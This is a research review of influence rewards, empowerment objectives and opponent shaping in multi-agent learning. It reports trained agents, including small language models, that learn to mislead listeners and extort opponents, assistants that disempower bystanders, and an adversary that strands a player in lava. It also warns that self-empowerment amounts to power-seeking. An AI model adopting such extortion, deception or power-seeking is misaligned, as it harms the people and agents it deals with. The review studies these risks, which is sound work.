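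Lin and Chen show how a speaker can exploit such a listener. Two situations, A and B, are equally likely, and only the speaker knows which has occurred. A safe action always gives the listener a reward of 0, while a bold action gives 1 in B and −1 in A. A third action gives a tiny reward in A and −1 in B. The speaker reports the truth for the first half of the rounds and then swaps the two messages. The listener responds to each message with the action that has the highest total reward so far for that message, so it keeps taking the bold action after the message that used to mean B.

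Over 1,000 rounds, the listener gains about 250 points in the first half and loses about 250 in the second, ending roughly where it would have been if it had always played safe. Its long-run guarantee holds, but for 500 rounds it would have done better to ignore the speaker. The speaker gains more than it could from a listener that knew its policy. Lin and Chen also prove that a stronger class of algorithms prevents this kind of exploitation. A listener using one of these algorithms couldn't have gained much by consistently replacing one action with another after a given message, such as playing safe whenever it had chosen to be bold.

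The influence reward is computed from the listener's current response, so a speaker that misleads a trusting listener earns as much reward as one that tells the truth. The loss of influence that should deter lying in repeated encounters begins only after the listener's policy changes.

Being able to ignore messages protects a listener's average payoff across encounters, but not its payoff in each one, because it has no time to change its policy within a single encounter. Suppose a listener meets a new speaker each time, and the speaker points left or right to a hidden apple. If 20 per cent of speakers lie, the listener should always go where the speaker points, since it will find the apple 80 per cent of the time. But it gets nothing whenever it meets a liar, whereas guessing would have found the apple half the time. As long as fewer than half of all speakers lie, the liars have as much influence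 as the honest speakers.

Even a fully adapted listener can lose if the speaker can also punish it. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule this out by assuming that the speaker cannot affect the listener's payoffs. Kamenica (2019) also distinguishes persuasion, which works through information, from incentives such as payments and threats of violence. In Cleanup and Harvest, the same agent can send messages and fire the fining beam, so a symbol can come to mean "go left or I may fire". Every step of the argument holds for this symbol, because it gives the listener useful information: obeying avoids a fine. As in the earlier example of demands backed by punishment, the listener does better to obey than to refuse, but it would lose nothing if the speaker were absent. Listeners that obeyed would also earn more than those that refused, so extortion could produce a positive correlation between influence and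 reward too.

Jaques and colleagues' design makes this less likely because the policy that fires the beam receives no influence reward, so it has no direct incentive to punish disobedience. The symbol policy could still exploit fines that the agent had other reasons to impose, such as keeping rivals out of an orchard.

The channel also broadcasts each symbol to every agent, and a listener that ignores a message is still affected by how the others respond to it. Suppose a symbol in Harvest reveals to all five agents where the last apples are. If the others hurry there, each agent does better by hurrying too, but together they may strip a patch that would have grown back if nobody had known about it. All five could then end up worse off than if the channel had not existed. Judging by the group totals, this does not appear to have been the main effect in the experiments.

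Finally, the argument assumes that a message cannot change the listener's reward. This is reasonable for agents whose designer has fixed their reward. The working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) also takes the listener's preferences as given. People's preferences are less stable, which matters for language models trained to persuade them. Suppose the prosecutor gives no evidence but convinces the judge that acquitting a guilty person is three times as bad as convicting an innocent one. She will now convict whenever she thinks guilt is at least 25 per cent likely, which means convicting everyone. The share of correct verdicts falls from 70 to 30 per cent, which is worse by her original standard. But convicting everyone is the best she can do without evidence by her new standard, so she has no reason to wish she had ignored him.

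## How does power over others differ from empowering them?

An agent that can steer another has power over it, but this may not make the other agent any better able to steer itself. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. A designer can use this measure to reward either controlling others or giving them control, depending on whose actions are measured and whose later observations they affect.

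### One lift and three objectives

In an invented example, a target is inside a lift that serves eight floors, but the cabin's buttons don't work. The influencer has three options. It can walk into an open courtyard, where it could step in four directions or stand still. It can enter a control booth and keep control of the lift, using a desk that can send it to any floor. Or it can enter the booth and permanently hand control to the cabin, which makes the buttons work and disconnects the desk. Inside the booth, the influencer's only moves are to stay or leave. Each agent observes only its own location, and the calculation looks one move ahead.

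| Influencer's choice | Its own empowerment | Its transfer empowerment over the target | The target's own empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks into the courtyard | 2.32 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Keeps the desk | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Hands control to the cabin | 1 bit | 0 bits | 3 bits |

An agent that maximises its own empowerment walks into the courtyard and leaves the target stuck. An agent that maximises its transfer empowerment keeps control of the desk, so it picks the target's floor. An agent that maximises the target's empowerment makes the cabin's buttons work, so the target picks the floor. The agent's transfer empowerment at the desk and the target's empowerment in the cabin are both 3 bits because the choice is among the same eight floors, and they differ only in who makes it.

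Shared control can reduce the target's empowerment by more than the share of trips it loses. Suppose both sets of buttons work, but on half of all trips the desk overrides the cabin and sends the lift to a random floor. The target still arrives where it wanted 56 per cent of the time, since the random floor is sometimes the right one. But its empowerment falls from 3 bits to 0.78, a loss of about three-quarters, because the floor it reaches is now weak evidence of the button it pressed.

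The two kinds of control can also coexist. If the target could call out a floor and the influencer at the desk always obeyed, the target would have its full 3 bits and the influencer would keep its 3 bits of transfer empowerment. However, the target would have this control only while the influencer kept obeying.

### A villain and a companion built from the same parts

Guckelsberger and colleagues combined all three quantities in their computer-controlled adversary for a dungeon game. On each turn, the character picks the action that maximises the expected value of

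0.5 × its own empowerment − 0.5 × the player's empowerment + 0.1 × its transfer empowerment over the player.

The character computes empowerment without learning, by working out where its possible actions could lead over the next three steps. It assumes that the player is equally likely to make any move. The team also made actions fail more often as a character's health falls, so that an injury lowers empowerment immediately.

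In one experiment, the adversary and the player stood on a platform surrounded by lava. Each had four health points and lost one for every turn in the lava. When the adversary could only move or wait, it closed in on the player and blocked its path. When it could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back to the platform.

The team then let the adversary heal the player by one point per turn. The adversary still pushed the player into the lava, but now healed the player when they were close to death. This kept the player alive with too little health to get back to the platform. Guckelsberger and colleagues compare this behaviour to a super-villain's.

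The formula explains both parts of this behaviour. It gives the player's empowerment a negative weight, so the adversary scores higher when the player is stranded in lava and has little empowerment. According to the team, keeping the player alive also raises the adversary's own empowerment, because the adversary can still control it. When the team reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, the adversary let the player die.

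The team had told this character to minimise the player's empowerment, so the experiment shows what control over another agent can look like, not what an agent would do if it maximised transfer empowerment alone.

The same study gives some hints about transfer empowerment alone. The team mapped it across a walled arena and concluded that an adversary that considered nothing else would move closer to the player. In another level, the adversary could step on triggers that fired distant turrets, and its transfer empowerment was highest near the trigger for whichever turret could hit the player. An agent that maximised only transfer empowerment would have a reason to stand by that trigger but no direct reason to fire, because the measure counts the option to fire, whether or not the agent uses it, and killing the player would presumably end the agent's influence. The actual adversary did fire,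 because injuring the player reduced the player's empowerment.

Two years earlier, in 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, had used the same three quantities to design a companion that helps the player. (An NPC, or non-player character, is one that the computer controls.)

| Character | Weight on its own empowerment | Weight on the player's empowerment | Weight on transfer empowerment |
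|---|---|---|---|
| Companion (2016) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Adversary (2018) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The companion looked two steps ahead. In one scene, an enemy was about to shoot the player, and the companion killed the enemy whenever the weight on the player's empowerment was above zero, whatever the other two weights were. In another scene, enemies threatened the companion and the player at once. If the player could survive a hit, the companion saved itself first and then killed the player's attacker. If the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself.

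Transfer empowerment kept the companion within reach of the player. If the companion had maximized only its own empowerment, it would have stayed in the middle of a room, where it had the most freedom of movement. With a transfer weight of at least 0.3, it followed the player down a narrow corridor.

Both characters therefore have a positive weight on transfer empowerment, and the companion's is larger. A character can use its ability to affect the player to rescue or torment the player, and the sign of the weight on the player's own empowerment determines which. Christoph Salge, who worked on both characters, described the companion's three motivations in plain language for CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, in *Games that auto-create content including non-player character behaviour*. One was that "it wants to help you", which seems to refer to transfer empowerment,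 a term that the adversary's formula also contains.

The designers also had to correct some of the companion's behaviour by hand. At first it avoided the player's line of fire, because it predicted that the player was as likely to shoot it as to do anything else. The designers fixed this by excluding from its predictions any player action that could kill it. Both studies describe behaviour in selected scenes and report no success rates, so they are better evidence of what these formulas can produce than of how often they do.

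### Dominance without hostility

An agent can also come to dominate another even when its objective has no term for the other. Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums side by side, with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent controls a motor at its own hinge, observes only its own angle and acts to maximise its own empowerment over the next 1.3 seconds. This usually means swinging upright, because a small push to an upright pendulum has a large effect on where it ends up.

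When one motor was much stronger than the other, the stronger agent tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. When the motors had similar strength, both pendulums could swing upright together. Each agent then had high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent in a very unequal pair. An agent that cared only about its own empowerment would therefore do better with a weak partner, and would have a reason to weaken its partner if it could.

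The team then changed one agent's objective so that it maximised its partner's empowerment instead of its own. The partner could now get upright over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some where it would have failed alone. Giving the helper a stronger motor widened the range further, so the strength that had allowed one agent to dominate now made it a better helper. Shah and colleagues point out that the helper maximises the partner's control over the partner's own angle, rather than the helper's influence over the partner.

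Helping one agent in this way can reduce the control that others have. In a simulated flock of 100 agents, Shah and colleagues chose one as the leader and had the other 99 maximise its empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader flew in the opposite direction to the rest, who lined up with one another. The researchers describe the followers as sacrificing their own freedom of direction so that the leader could differ from the group.

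### Assistants that maximise a person's empowerment

Many assistants are designed to infer a person's goal and then help achieve it, so if they infer wrongly, they work towards the wrong goal. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment does not need to infer the goal, because it tries to put many outcomes within the person's reach, ideally including the one they want.

Yuqing Du and others proposed this in 2020 in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, and estimated empowerment by simulating random sequences of actions. In 2024, Vivek Myers and others used "effective empowerment" in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, defined as the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under the person's own policy. It is easier to estimate in large problems because it doesn't require maximising over all possible policies.

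Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) note in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that such work had typically used simple grids or game-like environments. They applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. They complain that existing assistants often write a large block of code based on a wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix.

Their method, Empower, cuts each finished program at a random point. A language model estimates how likely the text after the cut is, given the text before it. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, about 80 per cent in the team's simulations, and then to stop. It therefore fills in the predictable parts and stops when the programmer has a real choice to make.

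The method relies on the same entropy bound that limits a predictable influencer's reward. If the programmer's next words are predictable, typing them gives the programmer little control over what follows. Unpredictable words may also have little effect. Mutual information can be high even for a trivial choice. A programmer who calls a variable "total" instead of "sum" will repeat that name throughout the program, so the choice is informative about the later text, but the program works the same either way.

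In simulations with another language model as the programmer, assistants trained with Empower raised the success rate on difficult coding problems by an average of 192 per cent compared with a conventionally trained assistant. Ellis and colleagues also ran a double-blind study in which 18 people tried Empower and an untrained model limited to short suggestions. Fourteen said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other model's. The threshold for this study was much lower, at about 6 per cent probability, because pilot participants had preferred it.

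Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. Participants may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. That fits the idea of leaving decisions to the programmer, but preferences and acceptance rates do not measure how much control participants had.

An empowerment objective is safe only if it aims to increase the right agent's empowerment. Ellis and colleagues warn that someone could train an assistant to increase its own empowerment, which would create a general power-seeking agent.

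### What happens to bystanders

An assistant that empowers its user has no reason to consider anyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied the effect on a bystander, someone who shares the environment but whom the assistant is not trying to help. They built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated grid worlds in which a user and a bystander walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached. Boxes can block their way, and an assistant can move the boxes.

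The team trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. They then added up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, giving later steps less weight, and counted the bystander as disempowered if the total was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

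| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues summarise these results as a range of 27 to 96 per cent across both objectives. For assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, the range was 27 to 56 per cent. The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only for assistants that could move any box.

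Under goal inference, the assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so repeatedly when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. They think the empowerment objective removed the incentive to freeze the bystander because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random. If they are right, the bystander was safer under the empowerment objective because of a modelling assumption, not because the objective gave any weight to its interests.

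Empowerment-maximising assistants caused harm in other ways. One that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stayed in it. In a third layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no need to go there.

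Whether the trapped bystander lost anything depends on the baseline. The baseline here is a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box by accident, so failing to move it counts as disempowerment. If the baseline were no assistant, the bystander would be trapped either way and the assistant would have taken nothing from it. The random baseline could also make an assistant look better than it is. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will presumably sometimes do so, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet.

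The layouts also affect the figures. Each grid was only five squares by five, and the program that generated the grids trapped the user at the start by placing boxes next to it, which gave the assistant something to do. The percentages show that bystanders can easily lose control in cramped spaces, but they are not estimates of how often this would happen around real assistants.

Yang and colleagues prove a general condition for this kind of loss. An action is a trade-off if it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least some amount δ. If the trained assistant chooses trade-offs more often than the random one, by a discounted total of η, the bystander loses at least ηδ through them. The bystander is worse off overall if this loss exceeds everything it gains from the assistant's other behaviour. For example, with η = 10 and δ = 0.2 bits, the loss is at least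 2 bits, so gains of 1.5 bits elsewhere would not offset it. The condition mostly just adds up gains and losses, but it shows that opportunities to harm a bystander matter only if the assistant's policy uses them.

### Empowering several people at once

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that did this by maximising joint empowerment, the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They credit the approach to van der Heiden and colleagues. The test used a separate set of 110 layouts, in which agents had to pick up a key before entering a goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts.

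Compared with that assistant, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. Some loss to the user may be acceptable if the assistant had been helping the user at someone else's expense. Yang and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to choose the weights, and that with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

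A plain sum can also favour leaving one person with no choice. Suppose an assistant can arrange a building so that the user can reach 16 rooms and the bystander can reach only the room they are already in, or so that the user can reach 5 rooms and the bystander 3. The first arrangement totals 4 + 0 = 4 bits, and the second totals 2.32 + 1.58 ≈ 3.91 bits. Adding bits is equivalent to multiplying the numbers of options, so a large enough gain for the user can outweigh the bystander's loss of all choice.

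Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a total that gives more weight to people with little power. If I is each person's power in bits, the total is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people,

where the positive number ξ helps set how strongly the measure favours equality. With ξ at 1, the unequal building scores −0.09 and the more equal one scores 0.91, so the ranking is reversed. Adding a person with unlimited power would leave P unchanged. The formula still requires the assistant to count the bystander as one of the people it serves, which the assistants in the main Disempower-Grid experiments did not do.

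### Is more control the same as a better life?

Empowerment counts the outcomes a target can reach, whether or not anyone wants them. In the lift example, a target with access to eight floors has 3 bits of empowerment even if its home is on none of them. A lift that can only take the target home or stay where it is gives the target 1 bit. An assistant that maximised the target's empowerment would choose the eight-floor lift, but most people who wanted to go home would choose the other one.

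Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment has no clear interpretation as the ability to achieve goals. Their alternative starts with C, the probability that a person would reach a given goal, reduced if reaching it takes longer. It then adds up these values over all the goals the person might have:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over possible goals.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 (Heitzig and Potham suggest 2), which makes reliable control count for more. Suppose one lift has two buttons, each of which always leads to its own floor. Another lift has two buttons, each of which leads at random to one of two floors, and the buttons share no floors, so there are four in all. Both lifts give a passenger 1 bit of empowerment, because the floor always reveals which button the passenger pressed. If the four floors are the possible goals and delay is ignored, the reliable lift scores log₂(1² + 1²) =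 1 bit on their measure, and the unreliable one scores log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0.

Heitzig and Potham's measure can also account for what a person knows. Suppose none of the eight buttons in the lift has a label, and the target presses one at random. Its effective empowerment is 3 bits, the maximum, although it reaches the floor it wants only one time in eight. If it learned which button led home and always pressed that one, its effective empowerment would fall to 0, because its action would be completely predictable. Yang and colleagues avoid this drop by having the program try each of the agent's actions equally often when it estimates empowerment. Heitzig and Potham instead model how the person would act for each goal, so labelling the buttons would increase the person's measured power.

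Heitzig and Potham deliberately do not estimate which goals a person has, because goals change and are hard to infer. Their measure therefore counts home as only one possible goal among many, so it has the same difficulty with the missing home floor. They hypothesise that an assistant can be both safe and useful without knowing people's goals, but their paper is theoretical and they leave the experiments to a companion paper.

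People can also be well off while having little control. A patient under anaesthetic has no empowerment but may benefit greatly from the operation. A person may also reasonably hand over a tedious decision, and an assistant that insisted on preserving every choice would be a nuisance. These cases differ from the player in the lava because the person agreed to give up control, usually for a limited time.

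However, agreement in the moment is not always a good guide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a preference model, a program that scores an assistant's possible responses by how likely people are to prefer them, on 360 artificial prompts written to elicit disempowering responses. The model sometimes scored a potentially disempowering response above available alternatives that were not, possibly because people favour such responses in the short term. The study suggests training preference models to take empowerment into account as well. Empowerment would then correct for the focus on immediate satisfaction without replacing welfare.

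The result of such a correction depends on its time horizon. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, connects empowerment with learning because knowledge helps people shape their future. In its learning tests, an assistant scores well if it guides a student through a problem without giving away the answer. An assistant trained like Empower might complete the predictable lines of a beginner's program. The beginner would finish sooner, but might miss the practice they most need.

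## What have agents learned to do when influence paid?

There is very little direct evidence from agents trained with an influence reward in a game where they could either help or harm their targets, and most of it comes from experiments by Jaques and colleagues. There is more indirect evidence, from agents that receive no reward for influence but can raise their own return by changing how another agent behaves or learns. Such agents have learned to cooperate in some experiments and to extort in others.

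### A movement that became a signal

The clearest example is a Cleanup run in which an influencer moved only to fetch apples, so other agents could infer from its movements whether apples had grown where they couldn't see. Jaques and colleagues found this run, which had only one influencer, among the high-scoring runs of their first experiment. They compare the influencer's behaviour to a binary code and to the waggle dance of bees, and report a similar effect in Harvest.

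Standing still matters because a movement carries little information if the agent also moves for other reasons. Suppose an apple is in reach on 20 per cent of steps, and the influencer always goes after it. If the influencer also wanders on half of the remaining steps, a target that sees it move can raise its estimate of the probability of an apple from 20 to 33 per cent. If the influencer otherwise stands still, the estimate rises to 100 per cent, and the target has much more reason to respond.

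The signal was probably useful to the agents that saw it, but the run is not a clear case of help. The influencer was on its way to eat the apple it revealed, so a target that followed would gain only if there were more apples nearby. Because the influencer moved only to collect apples, it also seems to have left the river to others, and may have been free-riding on the targets' cleaning.

### What the experiment leaves open

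As a control, the experiment included agents that could see one another's actions but received no influence reward. They did better than standard agents but worse than agents with the reward, so the extra information did not account for all of the gains.

The way the team chose its settings is a bigger problem for this question. Each result comes from the best settings in a random search, with five training runs that differed only in their random seed. The search covered the influence weight β, the number of influencers and the speed at which β was phased in. The paper does not define "best", but it presumably means the highest total reward for the group. This is a reasonable way to show what a method can achieve, but it leaves out the cases that matter here, because a value of β that led influencers to harm the group would not have been selected. Jaques and colleagues also plotted the five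 best settings for each method, and influence kept its advantage, but those settings come from the top of the same ranking. The paper gives only the winning values of β, so readers cannot see what happens as β grows.

The group's total reward also does not show how each agent fared. The total in Cleanup would have risen by the same 101 points if the influencer had gained 121 and each of the other four agents had lost 5. The equality-weighted totals make such a lopsided result unlikely, but they do not show whether a target earned more or less than it would have without an influencer. The team related influence to individual rewards only in the message experiment.

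A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured harm to targets under an influence reward, or that varied the reward's weight and reported each target's return. Du and colleagues did vary the weight in 2023, but their agents shared one team reward, so no agent could gain at a teammate's expense. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) rewards agents for both influencing and being influenced in one setting, and for influencing alone in another. In the combined setting, agents receive no other reward, so there is no task payoff for an influencer to damage. Shah and colleagues leave influence over others to future work.

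The absence of reported harm is therefore weak evidence that influence rewards are safe. A stronger test would train agents at several values of β in a game with something like the gate described earlier, keep every run, and compare each target's return with its return when the influencer gets no bonus.

### Extortion in a repeated game

Most of the indirect evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, played many times by the same two players. In each round, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but in a repeated game each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. A player using tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other's last move.

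Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose an unfair split of the gains whatever the other player does. The extorter only has to remember the previous round. One such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
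| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

To see why this works, let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each of the four outcomes, in the order of the table. Counted directly, the extorter cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of rounds. Counted from the round before, it cooperates in a share (11/13)v₁ + (1/2)v₂ + (7/26)v₃. In a long game the two must agree, and subtracting one from the other and multiplying by 26 gives

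−4v₁ − 13v₂ + 7v₃ = 0.

These coefficients come from the payoffs. For each outcome, take the extorter's payoff minus 1, and subtract three times the victim's payoff minus 1. The results are −4, −13, 7 and 0. The equation therefore means that

extorter's average − 1 = 3 × (victim's average − 1).

The victim can earn more than 1 only if the extorter's gain above 1 is three times the victim's. This ratio is the extortion factor, and other probabilities produce other factors.

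| How often the victim cooperates | Extorter's average | Victim's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Against a victim that always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. The extorter averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or 3.73, and the victim averages (7 × 3)/11, or 1.91. A victim that only adjusts its play to raise its own score will end up always cooperating, and Press and Dyson find that giving in is the best response for such an "evolutionary" player.

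Whether extortion harms the victim depends on the baseline. The victim earns more than the 1 point it would get if both players always defected, but much less than the 3 it would get if both always cooperated.

Extortion does badly against itself. If both players enforce the rule with a factor of 3, each player's gain above 1 must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that extortion strategies, which belong to the zero-determinant class, are unstable in evolving populations. An extorter might avoid the problem by recognising fellow extorters, but according to the paper, other strategies would probably evolve ways around that.

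### Agents that shape how others learn

Press and Dyson derived their strategy mathematically. In opponent shaping, an agent learns to steer another agent's training, and researchers can see whether it learns extortion by itself. The opponent is usually a naive learner, which changes its policy to raise its own return and treats its own opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Two naive learners typically end up defecting against each other.

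Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) in 2018. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two agents' policies, a naive learner changes θ₁ to raise its return R₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to raise

R₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the opponent's next learning step will make. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can choose a policy that teaches its opponent to cooperate. Pairs of LOLA agents often arrived at tit-for-tat, which surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

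LOLA looks only one step ahead and requires knowledge of how its opponent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that removes both limits by treating the opponent's training as one long game. After each episode, the opponent updates its policy and M-FOS chooses its own policy for the next. M-FOS is trained to maximize its total return over 100 episodes, so it can accept a loss now to make the opponent more exploitable later.

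Each player scored −1 when both cooperated and −2 when both defected. When only one defected, the defector scored 0 and the other player −3. The table gives average scores, and those closer to zero are better.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
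| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner scored below −2, although it could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting. A fixed extortion strategy cannot push a victim that low. M-FOS did so by playing tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated, then alternating between an extortion-like policy and defection. The naive learner changed its policy only a little after each episode, so it was always responding to M-FOS's previous policy. Lin and Chen's speaker exploited a slow listener in much the same way.

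According to the paper's introduction, M-FOS discovered how to extort naive learners. The clearest evidence of extortion in the results comes from a different opponent, which sees M-FOS's next policy and plays the best response. M-FOS averaged −0.71 against this opponent, and the two agents' payoffs lay close to the straight line that Press and Dyson's theory predicts.

M-FOS's success against LOLA is less certain. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better result. With a genetic algorithm, M-FOS scored −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but with a standard reinforcement-learning method the two nearly tied, at −1.03 and −1.02. M-FOS exploited the naive learner under both methods.

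M-FOS also worked in the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a small grid and each can take coins that belong to the other. It scored 44.26 against a standard learner's −24.62. When two M-FOS agents played each other, each scored 20.56. Zhou and colleagues object that M-FOS must train against opponents it can repeatedly reset to their starting policies, which real rivals would be unlikely to allow.

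### Language models and learning within a game

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the idea to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They trained pairs of copies of a small open model, gemma-2-2b-it, to play repeated games by outputting one letter per round. An ordinary learner updated after each episode of 20 rounds. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its play had changed its opponent.

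| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector received a reward of 4. The shaper earned almost that maximum, while its opponent kept cooperating and earned almost nothing. The opponent could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, but it had not learned to do so by the end of training. In Chicken, each player gains by going straight if the other swerves, but both lose heavily if neither swerves. The shaper learned early to go straight, and its opponent learned to swerve.

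A control shows that the shaper's advantage did not come from information alone. When one of two ordinary learners received a summary of the current episode, both still earned 1.00 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The results held across five random seeds and several changes to the prompt. However, the team adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents, so the scores reflect a well-tuned shaper. The model was also small, and the agents could produce only one letter, so they could not bargain in words as Smith and colleagues' agents did.

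Agents can also learn to extort an opponent that is no longer being trained but still adapts during play. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, which choose each move from the whole history of the current game. They first trained an agent against a wide range of randomly generated strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent's strategy within a 100-round game and play the best response. They then stopped training this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting the way it adapts.

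When the team trained two of these extorters against each other, both became more cooperative. The arithmetic above, in which two extorters are stuck at 1 point each, assumes that their rules never change, whereas the trained extorters could still adapt. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced the change.

Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation more directly by training agents from the start in a mixed population, with half of their games against other learners and half against random fixed strategies. Agents ended in mutual defection if they trained only with another learner, or if they trained in a mixed population but were told whom they were facing.

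### From rewards for return to rewards for influence

The shapers in these experiments were rewarded for their own return, with no bonus for influence itself. They influenced their opponents only because it raised that return. The results show that agents can learn extortion through ordinary training when it raises their return, without anyone programming a threat, but they do not show that an influence reward would make extortion more likely.

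A one-step influence reward would make extortion less likely in one respect. The extorter does best against a victim that always cooperates, but such a victim's next move does not depend on what the extorter just did. The reward is therefore 0 bits, as it was for the standing threat that kept a target out of the orchard.

An influence reward could instead disrupt cooperation. Suppose an influencer plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against a target that uses tit-for-tat. If the influencer always cooperates, both earn 3 points per round, but the influence reward is zero. If it cooperates at random with probability p, the target copies each move one round later. Both then average 1 + 3p − p² points per round, and the influencer also receives an influence reward of H(p) bits, where H is entropy.

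The best such policy defects in about 3.5 per cent of rounds when the environmental weight is 1 and β is 0.224, the value from the basic Harvest run. If β rises to 2.521, the value from the version in which agents predict one another, the policy defects in 38 per cent of rounds, and both players' averages fall from 3 points to 2.47. The influencer is not exploiting the target, since it loses as many points as the target does. An agent rewarded only for its own return would not behave this way, so experiments with shapers cannot replace experiments with influence rewards.

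### When shaping led to cooperation

M-FOS exploited naive learners but cooperated with copies of itself, and the extorters in the study by Weis and colleagues also moved toward cooperation when they met an equal. Symmetry seems to help because each agent can punish the other, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. When Lu and colleagues ran LOLA in a version of Chicken where a crash loses each player 100 points, it learned to go straight and force its opponent to swerve, which earned it 0.94 against a naive learner. Two LOLA agents both went straight and averaged −85.96. Mutual pressure leads to cooperation only if the agents can back down in time. Symmetry isn't always necessary either. In the first experiment by Jaques and colleagues, group reward rose even though influencers and targets had separate roles.

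Adapting can make a target easier or harder to extort, depending on how it adapts. A target that always defects cannot be extorted, but it forgoes the gains from cooperation. One that adapts to raise its immediate return is easy to exploit, especially if it adapts slowly. To do better, the target has to recognise that the extorter may adapt too, and refuse to give in until it does. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

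People sometimes give in to extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and the volunteers knew they faced a computer, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one, and people eventually cooperated about equally with both. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extorters are harder to discipline when they receive a bonus for doing better than others. An influence reward is a different kind of bonus, but it could have a similar effect if pressuring others gave the extorter more influence.

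Repeated encounters can support either cooperation or extortion. Jaques and colleagues expect speakers who lie to lose influence over repeated encounters, and tit-for-tat requires more than one round. But an extorter also needs repeated rounds to teach its victim that cooperating is the better choice. Repetition favours cooperation only if the target can use later rounds to impose a loss on the influencer.

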